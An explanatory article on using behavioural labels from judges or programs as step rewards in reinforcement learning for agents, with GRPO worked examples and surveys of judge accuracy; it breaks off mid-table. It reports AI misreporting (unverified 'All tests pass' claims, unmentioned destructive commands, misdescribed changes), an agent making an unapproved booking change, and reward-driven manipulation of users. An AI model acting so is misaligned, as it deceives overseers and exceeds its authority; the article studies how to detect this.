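# Behavioural labels on agent steps as rewards in reinforcement learning

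## Agents, trajectories and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. AI developers use it to train agents, systems in which a language model works through a long task by issuing commands and reading the results. Usually an agent gets one score per attempt, at the end. If the task was to repair a piece of software, the score might be 1 if the software passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. For denser feedback, a second language model or an ordinary program can label individual steps. It reads the record of the attempt and notes where a named behaviour occurred, such as an edit to a file the agent had never opened. These notes are called behavioural labels, and the training procedure can count them towards the reward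 alongside the final score.

### The agent and its record

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software that executes commands, returns the results and handles failures such as a command that hangs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software a harness. The model and the harness work in a loop. The model reads everything so far, then writes some reasoning and an action. The harness executes the action, and the environment's response is added to the text that the model reads next. In the text game used as the example in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the action is "go south" and the response is "You are in front of a garden". For a coding agent, the action is a shell command or a file edit, and the response is the terminal's output.

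A trajectory, or trace, is the full, ordered record of one run. It starts with the instructions. In the scheme of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), an observation, reasoning and an action then repeat until the run ends, and the reward for the whole run comes last. A step is one action and the reasoning just before it. Trajectories can be long. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten current coding models chains of 20 programming requests. The median number of model calls per chain ranged from 182 to 739 across the models, or very roughly 9 to 37 per request.

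### How tests turn a run into pass or fail

The standard way to score a coding agent comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the report or request and the project's code, and must produce a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

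A run counts as a success only if it passes every test of two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human developers' fix is in, so they check the behaviour that the report asked for. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after that fix, and check that the patch has broken nothing else. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that yields no valid patch therefore all count as the same failure. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Current agents resolve more than 70% of a human-checked subset, according to *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

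The agent does not see the scoring tests. It can run the project's existing tests or write its own, and it stops when it judges the job done, often wrongly. The ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study submitted each request as complete, but only 66% to 84% of the submissions passed the hidden tests, depending on the model. Some of the failures came from earlier mistakes in the same chain, which the agent had also missed.

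### Policy, reward and advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the record so far. The trainer samples from those probabilities, so the same model produces different runs on the same task. Each run is called a rollout. The reward is a rollout's numerical score, and the advantage is how far the reward is above or below a baseline. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

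The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

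$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this formula with 16 rollouts per question.

Suppose a coding agent tries to repair a date parser in four runs, and one of them passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing run gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing run gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. With three passes and one failure, each pass gets about +0.58 and the failure gets about −1.73. The rarer result always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four runs pass, or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is then called a dead group.

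Two mechanisms limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability of an output beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty term grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. Neither mechanism distinguishes between steps. When each run gets a single reward, as described in *DeepSeekMath*, every token the model wrote in that run receives the same advantage, so a sensible command in a failed run gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that caused the failure.

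### Rewards, labels and judges

The pass/fail score is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end of the run. A process reward is a number given for a step or stage within the run. A trainer can use both. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's reward to include a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at a step, and zero otherwise.

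A behavioural label, or flag, records whether a named behaviour occurred at a step. Before the label can be used as a reward, somebody has to decide what number, if any, it is worth. A program can assign some labels by searching the command log. Others need a judge, a language model that reads steps or whole runs and assigns labels or scores.

A behavioural label records whether an agent did a particular thing, whereas a correctness score rates whether a step is right and a progress score rates whether it brought the run closer to success. Applying the label "claimed the tests pass without running them", for example, means comparing the agent's closing message with the commands it ran. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, did this for 14 set-ups of coding agents, with 18 runs each. The study counted such false claims together with destructive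 commands that the agent never mentioned and edits followed by almost no report. Google's Gemini CLI had one of these three faults in five of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most set-ups had none. There were too few runs to rank the set-ups reliably, but the behaviour does occur in commercial products and can be found by comparing what an agent reported with what it did.

Wang and colleagues make the same separation in their analysis of coding agents. Their process labels use only what is visible in the specification, the trajectory and the agent's code. These labels record, for instance, the strongest check the agent ran, or whether it stopped after a successful check, stopped without one, or ignored a failure. A second set, the diagnosis labels, also uses the hidden tests to explain why a stage failed. The separation matters because neither kind of evidence can replace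 the other. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which labels how coding agents end and report their runs, warns that a good label does not establish that a patch is correct. It adds that a patch later passing outside tests is no evidence of what the agent had verified when it stopped.

### A ten-step example

An invented run shows the difference. The agent has to repair `parse_date`, a function that should read dates with slashes day first but currently parses the 31 in 31/12/2026 as the month and raises an error. The bug report also includes a request to support two-digit years. None of the project's 40 tests involves a date with slashes.

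| Step | Action | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | `dates.py`, `tests/test_dates.py` and others | |
| 2 | Search for `parse_date` | One matching line, in `dates.py` | |
| 3 | Edit `dates.py` to put the day before the month | File saved | Edit without reading the file |
| 4 | Run the 40 tests | 37 pass, 3 fail: dates such as 2026-12-31 no longer parse | Useful test run |
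| 5 | Open `dates.py` and read it | The full code | |
| 6 | Edit again, so that the new order applies only to dates with slashes | File saved | |
| 7 | Call the function on 31/12/2026 | The correct date | |
| 8 | Reread the bug report | It also mentions 31/12/26 | |
| 9 | Add a pattern for two-digit years | File saved | |
| 10 | Submit with the message "Fixed. All tests pass." | The run ends | Unverified claim of success |

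The pattern from step 9 matches only the first two digits of a four-digit year, so 31/12/2026 now comes out as 31 December 2020. Repeating the call from step 7 would have exposed this bug. A hidden fail-to-pass test catches it, so the outcome reward is 0.

At step 3, the agent had seen only one line of the file it was changing. The test run at step 4 has its label because the agent responded to the output by reading the file and narrowing its edit. The label at step 10 is based on the log, which shows only one test run, ending in three failures and followed by two more edits.

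If the pattern at step 9 had one more character, tying it to the end of the date, it would be correct and the run would pass. All three labels would stay the same, because the agent's behaviour would be no different. If this run was one of the three failures in the group of four above, the group would now have two passes and two failures, and the run's advantage would rise from −0.58 to +1 on every step, including the blind edit and the unfounded claim.

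### Origins in mathematics

Early work on step-by-step supervision of language models used school mathematics, where each step is a line of a written solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first line with a major mistake. Earlier lines counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. A model trained only on final answers got about as many answers wrong as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but its correct answers more often rested on faulty reasoning (19.8% against 11.4%, with wide margins of error). One such solution reached the right number after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 800,000 steps, each marked positive,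 negative or neutral. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct, and used that model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. This method solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not train the problem-solving model itself by reinforcement learning.

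### When a step is an action

Uesato and colleagues pointed out that the contrast between judging results and judging steps applies to any sequence of actions, but they gave a reason for caution in extending their results beyond mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so the final answer contains a good deal of information about the steps. In their experiments, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the labels it had been trained on (77%). In other settings, bad behaviour can raise the score. Their example is an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction.

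Correctness is harder to define for an agent's steps than for steps in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the step labels used in mathematics as marking whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. Whether a line of algebra is correct is clear enough. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that the question has no clear answer for an agent browsing the web, since a bad click does little harm if the agent then presses the back button. A click that leads away from the goal may also be necessary, as when the agent has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment.

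Their substitute is a measure of progress. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the average outcome reward of the runs that continue from action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $V(s_t)$ the average over all the actions the policy might take there. The advantage of the single step is then

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose that in the date-parser run, 25% of all continuations from step 2 end in a pass, but only 20% of those that begin with the blind edit do. The edit's advantage is then 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, which is small because the agent tends to recover. The behavioural label on the same step is "yes", and would be "yes" even if blind edits raised the pass rate.

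An agent's actions also change the environment for its later steps. Cuadron and Gupta issued the same programming requests on code that an agent had silently broken and on the developers' own code, and the requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the broken code. The agents seldom noticed that the code was broken. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent did not detect the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one.

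## Why a single pass/fail result teaches little about a long task

In the date-parser run, one missing character at step 9 determined the score for all ten steps. Such a score doesn't show which steps mattered, and under GRPO it has no effect when every rollout in the group gets the same score. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single result is less informative when a task needs more steps, and that researchers respond by building denser signals for individual steps. Pass/fail training still works for some agents, and the experiments give a fairly good idea of which.

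### The same credit for every step

In the group of four runs with one pass, the ten-step run's −0.58 penalises the faulty pattern at step 9 and, equally, running the tests at step 4, reading the file at step 5, narrowing the edit at step 6 and trying out the function at step 7. In the run that passed, every action gets +1.73, including any that did not help it pass.

Over many runs, these errors tend to cancel out. Take the figures used earlier for the blind edit at step 3: 25% of all continuations from that point pass, but only 20% of those that begin with the edit. With a baseline of 0.25, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a run with the edit has an advantage of +0.75 if it passes and −0.25 if it fails. The average is

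$$0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times (-0.25) = -0.05$$

which is the same −0.05 that the step-level formula gave. So uniform credit pushes in the right direction on average, but the push is very noisy. One blind edit in five ends in a pass and gets reinforced. The rewards of these runs have a standard deviation of 0.4, eight times the effect that the trainer needs to pick up. Averaging over 64 runs brings the standard error down to the size of the effect, and halving it takes 256. All of those runs have to contain a blind edit in a comparable situation, and a long run contains many other choices whose effects are mixed into the same scores.

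Averaging over more rollouts does not help when a behaviour has no effect on the score. The agent made its unfounded claim at step 10, after its last edit to the code, so the claim could not change the result of the hidden tests. An honest message would also have earned 0, and in a passing run either message would have earned 1. Training only on those tests therefore gives the agent no incentive to report truthfully.

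### Groups in which every run fails

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step makes the run fail. It succeeds with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, over 100 steps, and less than 2% of the time over 200. Real agents recover from some mistakes, as the date-parser agent did after step 3, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed at a given error rate. Still, in *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected runs on four sets of coding tasks and found that the success rate fell steadily as the number of steps rose. Some of that decline is because harder tasks take more steps.

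A low success rate leads to dead groups. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a group of $G$ rollouts is dead with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a 5% success rate, all 16 rollouts fail 44% of the time, and at 1% they all fail 85% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the agent almost always solves is of just as little use for training.

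| Success rate | Dead groups, 8 rollouts | Dead groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and any wrong step fails the task. If it attempts a 100-step task 16 times, there is about a 10% chance that every attempt fails. For a 200-step task, that chance rises to about 75%. When all 16 attempts fail, they receive the same reward, so a training method that compares rewards within the group learns nothing from them.

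An average success rate can look healthy even when a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Song and colleagues had two existing models attempt each issue in their collection between 3 and 12 times. The models resolved 14,923 of the 27,661 issues at least once, but most issues were either always solved or never solved. Song and colleagues then picked runs for their own agent to imitate, keeping only issues with both successes and failures. The agent trained on these runs solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 61.4%.

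A trainer can discard dead groups, in which every rollout gets the same result, and sample other tasks until the batch is full. *CoTrace* (2026), a study of command-line agents, does this. It fills the batch with useful groups, but the discarded rollouts still use compute. At a 1% success rate, it takes on average almost seven groups of 16, or about 108 rollouts, to find one group that isn't dead. That group will usually contain a single pass, with an advantage of +3.87 on every step, and 15 failures with −0.26 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces everything the lucky run did, including any blind edits.

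Another remedy is to give partial credit. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026), from Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to use software tools. A judge with a checklist scored how much of each task the model had completed, so a run with three of five essential steps earned 0.6 where a pass/fail check would have given 0. According to the paper, most training batches would otherwise have produced no gradient and left the model unchanged. With partial credit, four failed runs that completed three, two, three and one of the five steps would have rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and advantages of about +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. The group would then produce a gradient, but all steps within a run would still have the same advantage.

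### When a zero comes from the setup

A reward of 0 can also mean that the agent didn't have a fair chance to succeed. In *CoTrace*'s early attempts at reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, the agent never submitted its work. Every run scored zero, so every advantage was also zero. The response length limit looked like a possible cause because the truncation rate was 88%. Raising the limit eliminated truncation, but the agent still never submitted its work.

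The fault was in the prompt. When the environment reset for a new task, the software discarded the formatted instructions and gave the agent the raw task description. A separate setting then overwrote the only other message that mentioned the submit command, so the agent had no instructions for submitting its work. Once the researchers restored the instructions and pointed the agent at the right working directory, some runs began to earn rewards.

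An agent too weak to do the task would have produced the same zeros, and *CoTrace* describes the episode as a data fault that looked like a limit on capability. The submission rate was more informative than the reward here because it measures one behaviour, counted from the logs. A rate of exactly zero in every run suggests a problem with the submission step in particular.

If the scoring program looks only at submitted work, even an agent that knows how to submit can get a misleading zero. For example, it may write a correct patch but reach its step limit while still checking it. The run then scores zero, and uniform credit counts that result against the edits that produced the patch.

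Some environments keep technical faults out of the score. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for testing and training office agents, reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. This catches a crashed server, but it would probably not have caught *CoTrace*'s fault, since nothing crashed. A stronger model can provide a further check, because a task it solves is at least solvable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ThinkingBox, used GPT-5.4 in this way when selecting training tasks for its largest experiment.

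### Where pass/fail is enough

ThinkingBox is also the best evidence against the need for step rewards. In it, an agent handles requests such as a refund or a change to an insurance policy at fictional companies, while a language model plays the customer. A program then compares the company's databases with the one correct final state. The agent is rewarded only at the end, with 1 if everything matches and 0 if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. A few tasks also have a check on the agent's closing message.

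*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on these rewards for 50 updates. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Its average success rate over all attempts rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, as Li and colleagues report. In one task, a traveller asks for a change to a $1,450 hotel booking that company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20, although nobody had labelled the step at which the agent should have stopped.

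The developers had chosen the training tasks to suit the method. They ran the untrained model several times on each task, estimated its success rate, and excluded tasks that it probably solved less than 8% of the time or at least 90% of the time. That left 187 tasks, none of them in the benchmark. They used groups of eight rollouts. A group that size is dead, meaning that all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, 51% of the time when the success rate is 8% and 43% of the time when it is close to 90%. Near the middle of the range, groups are almost never dead. The developers also replaced dead groups during training.

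Results for a smaller model in the same paper indicate how much the starting success rate may matter. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 5.7% to 13.3% overall. On retail tasks, it rose from 20% to 42%. In the other four domains, where it started below 5%, it gained 11 points on travel bookings, 4 on car insurance and about 1 each on bank and consulting support. The domains also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

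After its prompt was repaired, *CoTrace* still used only pass/fail rewards, and a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 67 to 79 solved tasks out of 102. Repeated evaluations typically differed by about two tasks and at most by five, so the gain is larger than the noise, although it comes from a single series of training rounds. Attempts to teach the same model by imitating successful runs produced no improvement. There was little to learn from with a 2-billion-parameter model, which solved 10 of the 102 tasks and produced almost no successful runs, or with a 27-billion-parameter model, which already solved 97.

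Pass/fail training mainly requires that the model already solve the training tasks some of the time. Task length also matters. ThinkingBox tasks need between four and nine actions on average, depending on the domain, and an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete nine steps in a row without error 83% of the time. *CoTrace* capped its runs at 40 steps. Neither experiment shows that pass/fail rewards would be enough for a task of several hundred steps that the agent hardly ever completes.

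Even when it works, this kind of training may mostly make an agent more consistent at what it could already do. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), an analysis from the Korean PyTorch community, reports that the number of tasks the 27-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Microsoft's team interprets this as sharpening, in which the model concentrates on approaches that work repeatedly and loses some that had worked only occasionally. That is a worthwhile tradeoff for a company that wants its booking policy followed every time, but it doesn't help with tasks the agent has never solved.

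The final check must also cover the behaviour the developers care about. A database check can train the agent not to make an unapproved room change, because the change shows up in the database, but a false report to the customer usually doesn't show up there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, an agent that makes the right changes and then misdescribes them can still pass.

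## How steps are labelled and how accurate the labels are

A judge that compared an agent's final message with its actions could catch the false reports that ThinkingBox's database check misses. Its designers would first have to decide four things, each of which introduces its own errors: what counts as one item to label, which behaviours to look for, how much of the run the judge may read and what form its answer takes.

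### The unit and the list of behaviours

The smallest unit a judge can label is a single step, but some mistakes develop over several steps, as when a research agent gradually reaches a wrong conclusion over several searches. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead labels spans, which are groups of steps related in meaning, and reports at least one faulty span in 1,890 of 2,790 runs. Larger units give the judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but a flagged span assigns blame to all its steps, including any correct ones. Labelling the whole run as one unit has the same credit-assignment problem as a pass/fail score, because it doesn't identify which steps were responsible for the result.

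The list of behaviours is usually called a taxonomy. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' errors into three groups: reasoning (such as inventing a tool's output), planning and coordination (such as drifting from the goal) and system execution (such as a missing access key). Annotators applied the list to 148 traces of web-research and coding agents and marked 841 errors. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of these, partly because the researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. The position of a label can also be a matter of convention. Judges were instructed to mark excessive tool calls at the last such call, and any other error where it first appears. If an agent made twenty needless calls, a reward based on those labels would penalise only the last one.

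MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for teams of cooperating agents, has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that its annotated set has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a language model judge assigned the labels with 94% accuracy against experts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Ask Your Advisor* also applied the taxonomy to failed runs, and human checkers agreed with the judge's main label in 87.5% of a sample of 40.

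A behaviour labelled as a failure mode isn't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents investigating faults. It found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of the failed ones, so a penalty for repetition would have applied to a larger share of the successful runs.

Long lists of labels are also hard to apply consistently. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two Gemini models sort the same mistakes into 88 categories within 10 families. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on the family but only 0.30 on the exact category. If each category carried its own penalty, the reward would depend heavily on which model assigned the labels.

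### What the judge may see

Some labels depend on later steps. A judge who had read the date-parser run only up to step 4 could not know that the test run there would prove useful. But a judge told that the run failed may blame the blind edit at step 3, although the agent had repaired the damage by step 6. Rahman and colleagues' annotators guard against this by counting a step as an error only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path to a solution.

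Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, measured how much a judge's scores change when it sees the whole run instead of only the run so far. Their main judge was JEV, a decision model that outputs a choice or a probability instead of text. In one run of the text game ALFWorld, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV scored each action on whether it had helped. When JEV saw only the run so far, it gave the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it saw the whole run, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76.

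The wording of the question also affected the scores. Across 462 recorded runs, all shown in full, Liu and colleagues compared "did this action help?" with "will the task succeed?". The second question has the same answer for every action in a finished run, so JEV's average scores were close, at 0.63 for actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. For the first question, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. The prompt for that question also included a warning against judging by the result: "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress."

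They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with each combination, adding half of each action's score, measured from the group's average, to its GRPO advantage.

| Training signal | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run so far, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Run so far, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
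| Whole run, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop. The outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper, so the gains over them are less certain than the differences among the other four rows. No run was longer than 30 actions. Still, with the same judge and the same view of the run, one change in the question made a difference of almost 14 points in the agents' ALFWorld scores.

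### The form of the answer

A yes/no label is easy to check, but a harmless detour and a destructive edit can get the same label. Labels with several classes separate the two, though judges apply fine distinctions inconsistently. A numerical score may not be more informative than either, because judges often use only part of the scale.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) asked two Gemini models to assess written descriptions of simulated moon landings, either by scoring each from 0 to 10 or by ranking several together. Yu then checked how often the scores or ranks put pairs of landings in the right order, counting ties as half right. The cheaper model was right 57% of the time with scores and 64% with rankings, and the stronger model 55% and 66%. When scoring, the stronger model gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs were tied. Ranking avoids most ties,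 but it still places one landing first when all eight in a group are bad.

### People, models and programs as labellers

Most tests of a judge compare its labels with human labels, which are slow to make and not fully reliable. In Deshpande and colleagues' project, annotating one trace took 30 to 40 minutes, or nearly two hours with four rounds of checking. Reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the labelled units they examined. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, so a judge that matched one annotator perfectly would still sometimes disagree with another.

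General language models are faster, and decision models are cheaper still. Liu and colleagues compared them on the 462 ALFWorld runs, where the game's internal state shows which actions achieved a subgoal. For a run with, say, four such actions, they took the judge's four highest-scored actions and counted how many of the right ones were missing. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model told to write out a probability, missed 49.6%. Decider v1.2, a decision model that the company Perplexity fine-tuned from it, missed 36.5% and cost 43% less per score. Part of the improvement doesn't need special training. When Liu and colleagues read the probability of the word "Yes" directly from the general model,

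$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

it missed 41.8%, though at about one and a half times Decider's cost. Scoring every action with JEV cost between $22 and $30 per training run, so price is no longer much of an obstacle. Accuracy still is, when even Decider misses more than a third of the actions that achieved something.

Programs make no mistakes about the exact condition they check, but a step can meet that condition and still be useless. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check that each step of a tool-using agent has the required tags and a plan in the required format, so a useless plan passes if its format is right. A second set of checks compares the agent's plan for a stage with a map of which tools depend on which others. Language models made that map by majority vote over a library of 50,011 tools, so it may contain errors, and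 an exact comparison with it can still give a wrong label. *ParaAgent* also multiplies the stage score by the quality of the final answer, so a well-formed plan gets no credit if the answer is worthless.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Finding where a failure began is harder than naming the kind of failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test the harder task, using failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the earliest decisive error, defined as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating 184 failed runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first annotations.

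The definition of a decisive error depends on what one imagines happening after a step is corrected. In the date-parser run, step 9 is decisive because correcting the blind edit at step 3 would not have helped if the agent had still written the faulty pattern at step 9. But the formal definition also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would fix step 9 too and make step 3 the earliest decisive error. Behavioural labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

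The scores from 2025 are now out of date. The best method in Zhang and colleagues' tests found the decisive step in 14.2% of runs and the responsible agent in 53.5%. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, a correct answer had to give both the location and the type of the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 18.3% on research traces and 5.0% on coding traces.

Some results from 2026 are better. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of failed runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% from hand-built ones. Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. Longer runs are still difficult. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on human-labelled runs of 20 to 200 steps. The best result for finding the first mistake was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy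 fell as runs got longer. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for this task did better than all six, so model size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

High scores should be compared with a simple baseline, such as always naming the same step. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model that found the exact step in 82% of runs from benchmarks left out of its training. With unfamiliar agent software, the model's accuracy over all runs was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step. In the traces of AI scientists in *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors occur at the first tool call, so a program that always names that call would be right equally often.

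### SeekJudge's nine classes

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that click and type in ordinary applications, and covers the work from label design to training. One 9-billion-parameter model is used in four roles. The first two turn the screenshots of each step into a few lines of text, one describing what changed and the other naming the item the agent clicked. The third reads this timeline and, where evidence is missing, picks a screenshot and sends the fourth a question about it. Showing the judge everything at once works less well. In a test with another judge, it became less accurate at deciding whether the task was complete as the researchers added more screenshots from the same run, even though the decisive one was always included.

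Every step gets one of nine classes, each with a fixed score.

| Class | When it applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a subgoal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where text alone doesn't settle it | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | On the right path, but fits no other class | 0 |
| Off path | A detour, or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
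| Missed correction | Continues past a visible sign of trouble | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result is already known | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | An error that a later step uses or that spoils the result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Claims completion of an unfinished task, with no earlier wrong action to blame | −0.15 |

Under the last definition, the unfounded "All tests pass" at step 10 of the date-parser run would not count as a false claim, because the faulty pattern at step 9 is a wrong action that caused the failure. These classes mix what the agent did with whether it worked, and a developer who wanted honest reports would need a separate label.

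The judge also gives the whole run seven scores from 0 to 100: how infeasible the goal was, how ambiguous it was, how appropriately the agent explored, how much of its path was redundant, how strong the evidence of success is, how strong the evidence of failure is, and how much of the task the agent completed. A small statistical model combines these scores into one run score. For training, Wan and colleagues drop the two scores about the goal because they can't distinguish between rollouts of the same task.

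A person labelled about 20 runs, and the coding agent Claude Code used those labels to revise the judging instructions. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, then followed the instructions to label runs of 10,905 tasks as training data for SeekJudge, a small model that learned to imitate their output. For the test set, people marked 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect. SeekJudge found 33.1% of the incorrect steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were actually incorrect. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept runs whose outcome was hard to judge, so both figures may be better on ordinary runs.

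In training, the reward for rollout *i* is its run score plus twice the average of its $N_i$ step scores:

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{run}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

Wan and colleagues trained two models in three settings (a browser, a presentation program and the operating system). On new tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average (standard error 1.15) than agents trained on the benchmark's own rule-based checks. The same checks measured success, so the comparison did not favour SeekJudge.

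It is less clear how much the step labels contributed. The researchers removed them in only one of the six cases, and success fell from 38.8% to 33.6%. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 points, so part of that drop could be due to chance. When they instead added each step's score to that step's own reward, results changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. Averaging the scores over a run may help because it reduces the effect of each labelling mistake. If the judge labels one neutral step in a 15-step run as a wrong action, the run's reward drops by 2 × 0.15 / 15 = 0.02. When scores are added to individual steps, that step loses a further 0.30.

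### How false alarms add up

Suppose a run of 50 steps contains one real error, and a judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good steps. On average it raises 0.9 correct flags and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 2.45} \approx 27\%$$

If each correct step has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a run of 50 correct steps gets at least one flag with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. This probability rises with the length of the run.

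| False-alarm rate per step | Flags that are right, 50 steps | Clean runs flagged, 50 steps | Flags that are right, 200 steps | Clean runs flagged, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
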